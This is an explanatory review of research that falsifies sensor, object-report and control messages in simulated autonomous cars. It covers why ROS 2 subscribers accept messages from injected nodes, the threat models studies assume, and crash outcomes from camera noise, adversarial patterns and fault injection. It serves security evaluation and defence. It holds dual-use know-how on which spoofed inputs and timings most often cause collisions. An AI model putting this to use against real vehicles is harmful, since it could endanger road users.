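# Spoofed perception and control messages in simulated autonomous driving: judging the studies, the harm and the safeguards

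## How a self-driving system passes messages, and what a false one can do

A self-driving car runs many programs at once, which coordinate by sending each other messages. One reads the cameras, another works out where the car is, and others choose a path and operate the pedals and steering. Most of these programs don't observe the road directly. For example, the program that plans a stop for a pedestrian relies on a message reporting where the pedestrian is. If that message is false, the car may brake on an empty road or fail to stop for someone in its path. Security researchers study this danger by falsifying messages inside simulated cars, often in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and recording whether the car brakes unnecessarily, leaves its lane or crashes.

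### From a stop sign to the brakes

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a stop sign. A camera behind the windscreen produces an image. A perception program finds the sign in the image and sends an object report, a message stating what it found and where, such as a stop sign forty metres ahead on the right. A planning program uses the report, the car's position and a map to work out a trajectory (a path with a speed at each point) that ends at the stop line. A control program compares the trajectory with the car's current motion and turns the difference into a brake command. The car slows, and the cycle repeats with the next image.

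Real systems have more links than this. Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology*, mapped the driving functions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, by reading its code. Their map has 61 components exchanging 73 kinds of data structure. A prediction program between perception and planning estimates what other road users will do next, such as change lanes. A localization program computes the car's position from satellite signals and supplies it to the rest. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026) describes a similar chain, from sensing to actuation, in Autoware, another open-source driving system. Some newer systems replace much of the chain with a single trained model. In either design, the driving agent is the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands.

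Each program in such a chain is a node. Nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics, usually one for each kind of information. A node that sends messages on a topic is a publisher, and a node that receives them is a subscriber. At the stop sign, the perception node publishes object reports and the planning node subscribes to them. Neither needs the other's address, because software called middleware carries the messages between them. Autoware's nodes run on ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System, version 2), an open framework for building robots and vehicles out of nodes. By default, ROS 2 relies on a messaging standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS). Apollo uses its own middleware, Cyber RT, but its nodes publish and subscribe in the same way.

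The effect of a false message depends on where it enters the chain. A false camera image still has to pass through perception, which may or may not misread it. A false object report bypasses perception, so planning bases its trajectory on a road wrongly reported as clear or a pedestrian who does not exist. A false brake command also bypasses planning, leaving only the checks between the control node and the vehicle. Dantas and colleagues describe a case in which planning outputs an erroneous trajectory, control computes too little deceleration from it, and the car hits whatever is in front. They give this hazard the car industry's highest risk rating, although the control node works as designed.

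### Why a subscriber accepts a false message

The official overview of ROS 2 describes it as "anonymous" publish/subscribe middleware, and the anonymity is deliberate. According to ROS 2's *About Topics*, a subscriber generally processes data without identifying which publisher sent it, so developers can swap publishers without disturbing the rest of the system. For example, an engineer can replace a camera driver, or use a recorded drive instead of a live camera, without changing the planning node.

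The same page adds that a subscriber can look up the sender of a message. In a default system, this lookup returns an identifier that came with the message but no proof that the identifier is genuine, much as a return address doesn't prove who posted a letter. This is consistent with the usual claim that a subscriber cannot tell who sent a message. Proof would need the security functions of DDS, and the design article for ROS 2 confirms that none of them is on by default; developers switch them on with a set of tools called SROS 2. Haque and colleagues assume in their threat model that, without these functions, any participant with access to the DDS network may publish to its topics. An attacker must still gain that access, and studies differ a good deal in their assumptions about how.

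An extra publisher does not look unusual either. *Understanding ROS2 Topics* explains that a ROS 2 topic can have several publishers and one or many subscribers, and Cyber RT allows the same. A car might have one detector working from camera images and another from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), both publishing obstacles on one topic so that planning can read them all there. An injected node, meaning one that does not belong to the system but whose messages the system accepts, can publish on that topic too, and its reports arrive among the true ones in the same format.

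ROS 2 requires publisher and subscriber to use the same message type, so the planning software cannot receive a camera image in place of an object report. This catches mismatched software but does little against false content because, as Haque and colleagues point out, a message of the correct type can still be meaningless. A decimal field can hold the special value "not a number", which results from operations such as zero divided by zero. Failing to check for that value may be harmless in a logging program but dangerous in a steering controller. A plausible number can also be wrong, such as a reported distance of forty metres to a stop sign that is ten metres away.

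### Sender, permission and truth

Three separate questions apply to any message in the car. Who sent it? Was that sender allowed to send it? Is the content true?

Whether a message's sender is known, whether that sender is permitted to publish it, and whether its content is true are separate questions, though the answers agree when a system is working properly. If the entertainment system publishes a trajectory under its own name, the sender is known but should not be publishing trajectories. Dantas and colleagues discuss this problem as "overprivilege": without countermeasures, any component, whether malicious or merely broken, can publish data that a safety-critical function then uses. If a technician's laptop publishes the car's correct speed without permission, the content is true but the sender is unauthorised. The security documentation for ROS 2 also separates identity from permission,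 with separate certificates for each, though one authority often issues both. No certificate shows whether the content is true. A system needs plausibility checks for that, which test a message against physics and other evidence.

A spoofed message is a well-formed message whose content or claimed origin is false. It differs from a physical attack on a sensor. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of physical attack. An attacker can alter the scene, for instance with markings on the road, patterns projected onto a sign or specially printed clothing, or can aim a signal at the sensor itself, such as laser light at a lidar or infrared light at a camera. In both cases the messages inside the car still come from the proper nodes, as when the camera sends a real image of a sign with a sticker on it.

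Papers in this field use "spoofing" in different ways, so two papers with the word in their titles may have very little in common. Many use it for the laser attack on a lidar, and Dantas and colleagues use it for false satellite-positioning signals. Haque and colleagues leave physical sensor spoofing out of their study and look at software weaknesses.

Engineers have traditionally put random faults under "safety" and deliberate attacks under "security", but Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robots and vehicles, observe that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure of perception. Haque and colleagues note that when no new messages arrive, a subscriber that checks neither timestamps nor whether the publisher is still running cannot tell an unchanged scene from a publisher that has stopped working.

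In the junction example, suppose planning receives a report that there is no stop sign ahead. This could happen in four ways, each listed below with the answers to the three questions.

| Cause of the false report | Does it come from the real perception node? | Is that sender allowed to publish it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injected node publishes it in perception's name | No | No | No |
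| An attacker has taken over the perception node | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sticker on the sign misleads the detector | Yes | Yes | No |
| The detector misses the sign in low sun | Yes | Yes | No |

The planning node gets the same report each time and the car drives on. Checking the sender would catch only the injected node. This is also why it makes sense for Dantas and colleagues to start their security analysis from a safety analysis. Without assuming an attacker, they identified four hazards and 21 scenarios that could lead to them, then asked how an intruder could cause each scenario. Their software listed 246 attack paths through Apollo. Such an analysis leaves out eavesdropping, because reading the car's messages does not by itself cause a collision.

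### Testing in a closed loop

Much of the research on fooling driving systems tests only the detector. Researchers alter stored images and count how many the detector gets wrong. Curran and colleagues complain that these tests rarely show whether the vehicle would do anything dangerous, and that the few papers demonstrating dangerous control do not establish the range of situations in which it occurs. A car whose detector misses a stop sign in one image out of five may still stop in time, because the next image shows the sign again from closer up. But a much rarer error could cause a crash if it came just when the car had to start braking.

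Tests based on recordings of human driving have limits. Early benchmarks scored a planned path by its average distance from the path the human driver took. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), which announces a driving-research challenge, explains that a plan that stays in its lane at a different speed can therefore score worse than one that swerves off the road. It also describes NAVSIM, a tool that plays a planned path forward for a few seconds and scores it for safety, comfort and progress. The agent does not replan during those seconds, so NAVSIM cannot show it recovering from a mistake or making the mistake worse.

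In a closed-loop test, the agent's commands move the simulated car, and the car's new position changes what its sensors pick up next. NVIDIA describes its AlpaSim simulator similarly. If a false pedestrian appears for a moment and vanishes, a closed-loop test will show whether the car hesitates or stops abruptly in front of a lorry. Feng and colleagues give the general reason for testing this way: when software drives a physical machine, the machine's motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it.

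Researchers run some of these tests in CARLA, which simulates cities, highways and rural roads with traffic, pedestrians and weather. It supplies data from simulated sensors along with the ground truth, an exact record of what is in the scene. CARLA's documentation lists among its uses the testing of complete driving systems in scenarios that would be too dangerous or impossible to stage on a road. Sending a car false brake commands in traffic is one such scenario. In simulation, a researcher can also repeat the same approach to the same junction with and without the false message, and check the ground truth to see whether a pedestrian was really there. Haque and colleagues note that companies such as Waymo and Tesla do not make their systems available for independent code analysis, which leaves outside researchers with open systems like Autoware and Apollo.

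As of December 2026, the current version of CARLA is 1.0, which runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 5.8. TIER IV (2026), the company behind Autoware, announced in November that it had contributed to native Autoware support in this version. CARLA 1.0 also supports ROS 2 natively. According to CARLA's *ROS 2 native interface*, the simulator itself publishes the sensor data and the simulated car subscribes to control commands, with no separate program translating between them. Autoware can therefore drive a simulated car much as it would a physical one, because a simulated camera is simply another publisher. The anonymity of publishers makes such experiments convenient, but it also means a false message can be accepted. Each car in CARLA takes commands through only one interface, so that two topics cannot compete for the steering, but this rule does not determine who may publish there.

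Older studies connected the simulator to ROS in other ways. CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024) moved the simulator from Unreal Engine 4 to 5 and introduced native ROS support. CARLA (2025) brought native ROS 2 support to the older Unreal Engine 4 line in version 0.9.16. A separate program for that older line, the ROS bridge, connects the simulator to ROS from outside. Comparisons between experiments need to account for the version and connection each one used.

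The connection can also fail without an attacker. CARLA's developers say in their ROS 2 documentation that large messages may be lost on the way to a subscriber, with no warning at either end. With the receiving computer on its default settings, a camera and a lidar that should have delivered ten samples a second delivered about two. An agent missing most of its images could well drive past a stop sign even without an attack. A crash after a false message is therefore weak evidence that the message caused it, until the researcher has shown that the same car, on the same computers, stops when nobody interferes.

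## Establishing what a study falsified and what access it assumed

"Spoofing" means different things in different papers, so a reader judging a study needs to establish where the false data entered the system, what access the researchers assumed, which software was driving and what they measured. Titles and abstracts often leave this unclear, so the reader needs to check the description of the experiment. If a paper reports several experiments, the reader needs to answer these questions for each one.

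### Where the falsehood entered

The entry point is the first value the researchers changed in the chain. Usually it is raw sensor data, an object report, the vehicle's position or a control command. Researchers who delete a pedestrian from the object reports bypass perception, so they don't learn whether anyone could have hidden the pedestrian from the camera.

The entry point may differ from the threat a paper is about. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studies stop signs altered to fool a detector. The team printed such signs, filmed them beside a road from 45 metres down to 4, and counted how often detectors recognised them at each distance. In the simulator, they then discarded true stop-sign reports to match those rates. The threat is physical, but in the simulation it took the form of missing object reports. This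 shortcut is sensible, though it relies on films shot with a phone on sunny days.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) alter the information that perception passes to control without specifying what caused the error. They reason that many different faults can produce the same false picture of the road. Such a study can show how much harm a false object does, but not how likely anyone is to create one.

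Some attacks falsify only the timing of sensor data. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) left the camera and lidar readings unaltered but made the system combine readings from different moments. A reader who checked only whether the readings were false would miss this attack.

### What access the researchers assumed

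Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, set out four channels through which an adversary could influence Autoware:

- a spoofed sensor stream, which feeds a perception or localization topic;
- a rogue participant, which joins the ROS 2 network and publishes on safety-relevant topics or subscribes to them;
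- a compromised upstream node, which sends messages of the correct type with stale, inconsistent or impossible values;
- manipulated map, route or localization inputs, which the software reads at start-up or while driving.

These channels overlap because some describe what is false (the spoofed stream and the manipulated map) and others describe who sends it (the rogue participant and the compromised node). A rogue participant that publishes false lidar data fits two channels, so it is better to record the content and the sender separately. The sender matters for defence because the security functions of ROS 2 are meant to keep out a participant without credentials, but a compromised node already has credentials.

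The same threat model excludes physical attacks on sensors, tampering with the software supply chain, and false messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment. Haque and colleagues, from the same research group, define the attacker differently in *LLMSec-AV*, published the following month. They include messages from other vehicles, remote-driving commands and calibration files if software inside the car forwards them. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), which falsifies vehicle-to-vehicle messages in a simulated wireless network, would therefore fall outside the August threat model but inside the September one.

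Many experiments assume that the attacker has already broken into the system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls its threat model "post-compromise", meaning that the attacker already knows the perception model completely and can change the data passing between components. This is a legitimate way to study damage, but any crash rate it yields applies only after a successful break-in, and the difficulty of breaking in remains unknown.

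The access a study assumes includes what the attacker knows about the system. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, attacks that need no inside knowledge of the system mostly target cameras, while lidar and radar attacks rely on full knowledge.

It also helps to separate what researchers assumed from what they did. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who can read a car's internal messages and change the commands sent to its throttle, brakes and steering. The researchers discuss how someone might gain that access, but in their experiments the commands were changed by a fault-injection program they had built into their own simulation platform.

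### Which software was driving

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that requires a human to stay ready to take over, whereas Apollo and Autoware are meant to drive without constant supervision. Their results therefore depend partly on a simulated driver. The simulation left out the hardware interface that checks OpenPilot's commands in a real car, although the researchers took that interface's limits into account. The software version also matters, since *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports that OpenPilot kept a greater distance from the car ahead than an earlier version had.

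The same falsehood can affect two systems differently. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used a tool called DriveFI to introduce errors into Apollo and DriveAV, a proprietary NVIDIA system. Apollo was vulnerable when lane markings or obstacles disappeared from perception's output. DriveAV was less vulnerable, partly because it has a separate neural network that detects free road without needing to recognise the obstacle. A result for Apollo is therefore weak evidence about a car with such a network, and if a study names only "an autonomous vehicle", the reader can't tell whether the tested system had one.

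### Why detector accuracy is not a measure of harm

Detector accuracy comes from testing a single model. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based driving agents, distinguishes this kind of test from running a whole system on recorded drives and from closed-loop testing.

The stop-sign experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how far a detector's score can diverge from what the car does. They tested published attacks that had worked against detectors, and the most effective made the detector miss the sign 71% of the time. They then ran the simulated car at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, ten times at each speed. The car never crossed the stop line under any of the attacks.

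The reason is where the misses occurred. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under one of the attacks, the detector still recognised the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. A tracking program, which remembers objects from one frame to the next, was therefore following the sign before the car needed to brake, so misses further away made no difference.

The 71% overstates the attack's effect because it includes failures that the detector produces on its own. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five furthest bands the detector missed even an unaltered sign every time. The same calculation for an unaltered sign gives a "success rate" of about 66%.

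Altered signs can still cause harm. When Wang and colleagues designed an attack with the car's braking and tracking in mind, the violation rate rose by around 70%. A reader could not have distinguished attacks that lead to violations from those that don't by the detector figure alone.

A detector score can also understate the danger. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for perception, a detector misses one car approaching a junction from the left on a collision course. Its F1 score, a standard measure that combines missed objects and false detections, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because it detects most other objects correctly. A detector score can be useful if researchers check it against driving outcomes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) does this by comparing its own metric with collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

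### Measures taken from the drive itself

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes an early fault-injection tool for CARLA from the group behind DriveFI, and uses several common measures. It tested an agent that had learned to drive by imitation and used one forward camera. The tool could introduce four classes of fault: false sensor or world measurements, hardware errors such as a corrupted control command, delayed or lost data, and noise in the agent's neural network. In preliminary results, traffic violations rose significantly when commands reached the car late.

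AVFI's mission success rate is the share of trips that the agent completes within a fixed time. Other studies report a similar measure, route completion. A car can score well on both while driving dangerously. *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (Sakhai, Sithu and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that wove across lanes and still finished its route.

Counting violations per kilometre would catch the weaving. In AVFI this measure covers lane violations, driving on the kerb and collisions, while accidents per kilometre covers only collisions. Violation counts need a baseline, because OpenPilot crossed lane lines about 0.46 times a second in Zhou and colleagues' simulations even when nobody was interfering. A count per kilometre can also miss a car that brakes to a halt on an open road, since the car may break no listed rule and covers no further distance. Zhou and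 colleagues deal with this by counting such a stop as a hazard, whether or not another vehicle hits the stopped car.

Time to violation is the time between a fault and the violation it causes, and it shows how long a driver or safety system has to react. Zhou and colleagues use a similar measure, time to hazard, and compare it with an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds. The measure is defined only for runs that end in a violation, so a reader also needs to know how many runs did. Otherwise, an attack that rarely succeeds but does so immediately would look more dangerous than one that nearly always succeeds after four seconds.

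Minimum distance, the closest the car comes to another road user, reveals near misses. Nascimento and colleagues found that one of their distortions, linear drift, significantly reduced this distance without significantly raising the odds of a collision. Counting only crashes would have shown no clear effect.

Collisions are the most obvious harm, but they require something to hit, and studies define them differently. In DriveFI, Jha and colleagues count a hazard when the car comes within one metre of the nearest obstacle in its path, and they describe these cases as collisions. Accident codes also differ between papers. "A2" means a rear-end collision for Zhou and colleagues but leaving the lane in the later OpenPilot study.

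### What a low failure count means

DriveFI shows that the number of failures depends strongly on which moments researchers test. Jha and colleagues first injected random errors into the graphics processor and the outputs of the driving programs. About 5,000 runs over several weeks produced no safety hazard. The software recalculated its outputs many times a second from fresh data, so a wrong value seldom lasted long enough to matter, and at most moments nothing was close enough to hit.

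They then searched for the dangerous moments. For any point in a drive, let *d*<sub>safe</sub> be the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d*<sub>stop</sub> the distance it needs to stop. The safety margin is

δ = *d*<sub>safe</sub> − *d*<sub>stop</sub>

and the car is safe while δ is above zero. A fault is critical if δ is positive without the fault but zero or negative with it. To estimate this without simulating every fault, the researchers trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable depends on others, on simulated drives with and without errors. For each recorded moment, the network predicted the car's next speed and heading if a particular value were wrong. From these the researchers calculated the new stopping distance.

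With 41 kinds of error and 2,400 moments, a single scenario had 98,400 possible faults, and simulating them one by one would have taken 615 days. The guided search picked out 561 critical faults across three scenarios in less than four hours. Simulating those took about 54 hours more, and 460 of them produced a hazard. These 460 faults came from only 68 of the 7,200 moments in the three scenarios. Typically, the software had only just registered a pedestrian at that moment, or a car had just begun to brake.

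A study that reports few failures may therefore have tested few dangerous moments. By the rule of three, no hazards in 5,000 runs suggests a hazard rate below about 0.06% for errors sampled in the same way. That bound is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can watch the road and choose when to act. Similarly, 82% of the chosen faults caused a hazard, but nobody should expect the same rate among faults on an ordinary drive.

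Results also depend on the scenario. In one of the three, the guided search found no critical faults, because every other vehicle was in a different lane. When a result is reassuring, a reader should check that the simulated road contained something the car could hit and that the error lasted long enough to affect the car.

A study may find no weakness because few of its tests ran. Haque and colleagues examined 740 places in Autoware's code and confirmed no weakness at any of them. They had asked language models to write 2,960 test programs, but only 652 ran, and all 37 crashes occurred in substitute code that a model had written in place of Autoware's own. The researchers attribute the result to these problems with the test programs, not to Autoware's safety.

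### Checking a citation against the experiment

In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (2025), Sakib, Martinez and colleagues used stolen credentials to send false messages to a physical research vehicle. They write in their introduction that simulation studies have shown how "spoofed control or perception nodes can mislead autonomous agents into unsafe actions", citing the CARLA study by Sakhai and colleagues.

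That study has seven attacks. Five falsify data from the camera, depth camera, lidar, satellite positioning and an event camera (a sensor that records changes in brightness). Another interrupts the flow of sensor data, and the last adds a bias to the steering. Sakhai and colleagues write that they made all these changes before the data reached the driving agent, in callback functions, which are code that runs when new sensor data arrives. This can't be quite right for the steering, which is the agent's output, but it does establish where they attacked the sensor data.

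The studies assume an attacker who has reached the sensor data but not necessarily the agent's internal workings. The researchers changed the data inside their own simulation program, without adding a node to any middleware.

The driving agent was a version of NEAT, a trained model that turns camera and depth images directly into control commands. It had no separate perception node, so an intruder had no object reports to imitate. The lidar and the event camera collected data for research but played no part in driving, so false lidar points could not have made this car brake. The researchers measured route completion, departure from the planned route and control stability in a closed loop.

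The study therefore supports the claim that corrupted sensor data may lead an agent in CARLA to drive unsafely. A spoofed node that delivered equally corrupted images would probably cause similar problems. But the study cannot show that such a node could join a network, that a subscriber would accept its messages, or that those messages would override the real sensor's while that sensor kept publishing. It also does not test the security functions of ROS 2.

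Shahriar and colleagues would be a better source for the sentence. In their Autoware simulation, a node impersonating a sensor did join the ROS 2 network, and they report collisions as well as braking for obstacles that were not there. Sakib and colleagues also used an impersonating node in their trials, so the mismatch affects their account of earlier work but not their own evidence.

### The main studies classified

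"No attacker" in the table means that the researchers introduced faults without assuming that anyone had broken in.

| Study | What the researchers falsified | Access assumed | Driving software and setting | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, AVFI | Sensor data, control commands, timing, neural-network values | No attacker | Imitation-learning agent in CARLA | Mission success, violations and accidents per kilometre, time to violation |
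| Jha and colleagues, DriveFI | Processor values and program outputs, including object reports and control commands | No attacker | Apollo in CARLA; DriveAV in DriveSim | Minimum distance, departure from lane |
| Zhou and colleagues | Control commands | Reading internal messages and changing commands | OpenPilot in CARLA, with a simulated driver | Hazards, accidents, alerts, lane crossings, time to hazard |
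| Wang and colleagues | Stop-sign reports, removed at rates measured with printed signs | Altering a roadside sign; no access to the car | Apollo's planner with other tracking and control programs, in the SVL simulator | Detector misses, stop-line violations |
| Sakhai and colleagues | Sensor data, vehicle position, steering commands | Access to the sensor data; no injected node | NEAT in CARLA | Route completion, departure from route, control stability |
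| Shahriar and colleagues, simulation | Timing of sensor data | Injected node on a ROS 2 network | Autoware in simulation | Collisions, unnecessary braking |
| Shahriar and colleagues, recorded data | Timing of camera and lidar data | Access to the in-vehicle network | None; perception models only | Detection and tracking accuracy |
| Nascimento and colleagues | Object information passed from perception to control | No attacker | Simulated vehicles in an open-source traffic simulator | Collisions, minimum distance |
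| *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* | Messages between vehicles | Falsifying messages on the wireless network | Receiving applications in the VaN3Twin simulator | Application decisions, commands, traffic outcomes |
| Sakib and colleagues | Object reports, control commands | Stolen ROS 2 credentials | Navigation software on a physical QCar2 | Observed stops, turns and acceleration |
| Haque and colleagues | Inputs to individual pieces of code | The four channels listed above | Autoware code, with no moving car | Confirmed software weaknesses |

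## False sensor data: what happened to the simulated car

False sensor data can leave a simulated car driving normally or make it crash on every run. The outcome depends mainly on which inputs the driving agent uses, how long the false data lasts, and whether another part of the software can correct the agent's mistake.

### One agent and seven falsifications

For *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems*, Sakhai and colleagues ran more than 160 drives in CARLA 0.9.15, each about six minutes long, for a total of roughly 16 hours. The scenarios included city junctions, highway lane changes, and pedestrians and vehicles that moved unpredictably. A version of NEAT drove the car throughout.

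Route completion was above 90% in normal driving and stayed above 50% when the researchers falsified data. The second figure could mean the car finished more than half its routes, or covered more than half the distance on average. Either way, many drives could have failed.

Two of the seven falsifications, of the lidar and the event camera, could not have affected the driving because the agent used neither sensor. If the 50% figure includes drives with only these falsifications, it makes the car look more robust than it was.

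The researchers replaced random pixels in the camera image with black or white ones, and this noise hid much of the scene. In one drive (episode 7), the car wove across lanes while the noise lasted, then corrected its course and reached its destination. False depth readings also disturbed its path on that drive, though less. In another drive (episode 5), the car alternated between accelerating and braking fully, moved erratically and hit a roadside fence. In a third (episode 27), it hit a traffic light at a junction, found its route again, and crashed a second time during a later attack, even with the researchers' defences switched on.

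These drives show that camera noise can cause a crash, but they are poor evidence about the other falsifications. Sakhai and colleagues do not report a separate crash rate for each falsification. Some drives contained several attacks in turn, so whether the car finished is weak evidence of any single attack's effect.

### From no effect to a crash on every run

*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli, 2022) gives separate counts for each falsification. The study tested an agent called Learning by Cheating, which sees through a single front camera and also receives the car's speed and a route instruction such as "turn left".

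The researchers compared clean runs with runs in which they altered the camera image at every step, using one of four methods. The car drove each of four routes 30 times per condition, for a total of 120 runs per condition. A run succeeded if the car arrived before a time limit, and it ended at the first collision.

| Camera images | Completed | Collisions | Timeouts | Red lights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
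| Unaltered | 96 | 19 | 5 | 28 of 417 |
| Shifted and rotated | 97 | 18 | 5 | 26 of 420 |
| Pixels changed using only the network's outputs | 62 | 56 | 2 | 162 of 339 |
| Pixels changed using the network's internal workings, first method | 20 | 99 | 1 | 156 of 227 |
| Pixels changed using the network's internal workings, second method | 0 | 120 | 0 | None reached |

With the last method, the car turned right as soon as it started, left the road and hit something. It never reached a traffic light. The shifted and rotated images made no measurable difference. These attacks all targeted the same camera on the same agent, so knowing only that the camera was falsified isn't enough to predict what the car will do.

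The two methods that used the network's internal workings did the most damage. The researchers tried only one configuration of each method and acknowledge that others would give different results, so this is only weak evidence that knowing those workings makes an attack worse.

The route made a large difference too. Under the attack that used only the network's outputs, the car completed 27 of 30 runs on the easiest route, which had a single right turn. It completed the same number in clean runs. On the hardest route it completed 4, compared with 15 in clean runs. Testing only the easiest route would have made the attack look harmless. The 30 repetitions are also less varied than they sound, because the other vehicles and pedestrians started from the same positions each time.

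Piazzesi and colleagues altered the images by changing the agent's own code. They noted that an attacker would have to capture each image between the camera and the driving computer, which usually means tampering with a cable inside the car. They considered such attacks very difficult in practice but did not rule out remote ones.

Huang, Ellis and Belguith (2025), in *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA*, tested two methods of altering camera images, one that needs the network's internal workings and one that does not. Collision rates rose from 12% to over 60% in the city and from 3% to over 95% on the motorway. The motorway went from being the safer setting to the more dangerous one, possibly because a faster car covers more ground before it can recover from a mistake.

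The same researchers found that even their fastest attack would need to run at least 60 times faster to keep up with a real car, which has less than 50 milliseconds to process an image and respond. That implies about three seconds of computing per image, in which time a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 90 metres. A simulator can pause while the computer works, so the collision rates describe what would happen if someone could produce such images instantly. This limitation doesn't apply to false data that needs little computing, such as the random noise in Sakhai and colleagues' drives, or to patterns that an attacker prepares in advance.

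### When only the camera is wrong

Many newer agents combine cameras with lidar, so correct lidar data might make up for a false camera image. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested this with two such agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. They falsified only the camera images, in three ways: blur, coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference, and small pixel changes meant to make the agent detect objects that are not there.

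Their main measure is the driving score from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving agents. It is

driving score = *R* × *P*

where *R* is the percentage of the route completed and *P* is a penalty that starts at 1. Each collision with a vehicle multiplies *P* by 0.6, each collision with a pedestrian by 0.5, and each red light the car runs by 0.7. A car that finishes its route after hitting two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

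The table gives the scores for blur, with the share of the route completed in brackets.

| Blurred images | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (100%) | 74.2 (74.2%) |
| Every frame | 0.1 (64.8%) | 1.5 (9.2%) |
| Some frames | 18 (100%) | 26.1 (74.7%) |
| Fewest frames | 36 (100%) | 70 (100%) |

When the blur was continuous, both cars left their lanes and eventually came up against an obstacle, despite the lidar. An agent trained with both sensors may depend on the camera for things that lidar detects poorly or not at all, such as the colour of a traffic light.

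With intermittent blur, the cars stayed about as close to the centre of the lane as usual, but their scores fell because of collisions and traffic offences. A study that measured only lane departure would have missed this harm.

Driving got worse as more frames were blurred, but the other two falsifications showed no such pattern. With the weaker of two levels of pixel change, Transfuser scored 23.4 when every frame was false, 1.1 when some were, and 60 when the fewest were. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the false part of the image covers something important at that moment. This would agree with the DriveFI results, in which only a small fraction of moments in a drive were dangerous.

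Chance is another likely reason. All the scores come from one route of 1,130 metres in heavy traffic, and one extra collision with a vehicle lowers a score of 60 to 36. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the nine tests with coloured strips, well above its score with clean images. Its clean score was lower because it drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time, and the strips are unlikely to have improved its driving.

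Interfuser's caution comes partly from a safety controller, which applies safety limits when the agent chooses its commands. Sahu and colleagues credit this controller with Interfuser's generally smaller losses. However, it helped little against continuous blur, and it kept the car from finishing an ordinary route on time.

### How another module overrules a misled network

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) test such components more directly in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. They placed a specially designed pattern on the road and let three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard (TCP, NEAT and Rails) drive over it, without changing the agents' code. The camera's messages were genuine, since the pattern was in the simulated scene, but a false image containing the same pattern would present the network with the same problem.

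The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the internal workings of the neural network but could not change the other sensors or the rest of the agent. They used two places in one of CARLA's towns, a straight road and a right turn. All three agents drove through both without a violation when there was no pattern.

The researchers first tried to make the car stop for no reason on the straight road. This worked against all three agents, and none completed its route. With TCP, they also tried a pattern of random noise, and the car drove on as normal, so it had been reacting to the design of the original pattern and not just to an unfamiliar object on the road. They repeated the TCP tests three times with the same result.

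The second aim was to make the car steer into the oncoming lane on the straight road or drive straight on at the turn. At first every attempt failed. The patterns misled the networks, but the false steering never reached the wheels.

To see why, it helps to follow a steering decision through TCP or NEAT. The network looks at the camera image and predicts waypoints, a short series of points for the car to drive through. The direction of these points gives an aim angle. A PID controller, a standard component in many kinds of machinery, then turns the aim angle into a steering command. If *e* is the difference between the direction the car should take and the direction it is taking, the controller calculates

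command = *K*<sub>P</sub> *e* + *K*<sub>I</sub> ∫ *e* d*t* + *K*<sub>D</sub> d*e*/d*t*

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error built up over time, and the third to how quickly the error is changing. The constants *K* set how much each term counts.

Before this calculation, the agent compares the network's waypoints with the route, which is a list of positions that the car should pass through. The agent knows its own position from satellite signals. If the waypoints point too far away from the next position on the list, the agent discards the network's aim angle and steers towards that position. Suppose the next position is straight ahead and a pattern on the road makes the network aim 20 degrees to the left. The difference is too large, so the agent sets the aim angle to zero and the car goes straight on.

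Wong and colleagues checked this explanation by interfering with the agents directly. They replaced the network's aim angle with a constant left turn, which is more than any pattern on the road could achieve, but the car still stayed in its lane. When they switched off TCP's rules and tried the pattern again, the car committed a lane violation. So TCP had stayed in its lane because of the rules, not because the pattern was weak.

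NEAT was different because the pattern still failed with its rules switched off. The researchers think the PID controller was probably responsible. A constant false angle did get through the controller once the rules were off. Perhaps the pattern changed the aim angle too briefly or too weakly for the controller to respond much, whereas the constant angle gave the error time to build up.

The researchers calculated from the positions on the Leaderboard's routes that the rule alone makes this kind of false steering impossible against TCP in at least 30% of that town's locations. That leaves up to 70% where the rule alone may not be enough. The driving tests covered only two places, so they cannot show how often an attack would succeed elsewhere.

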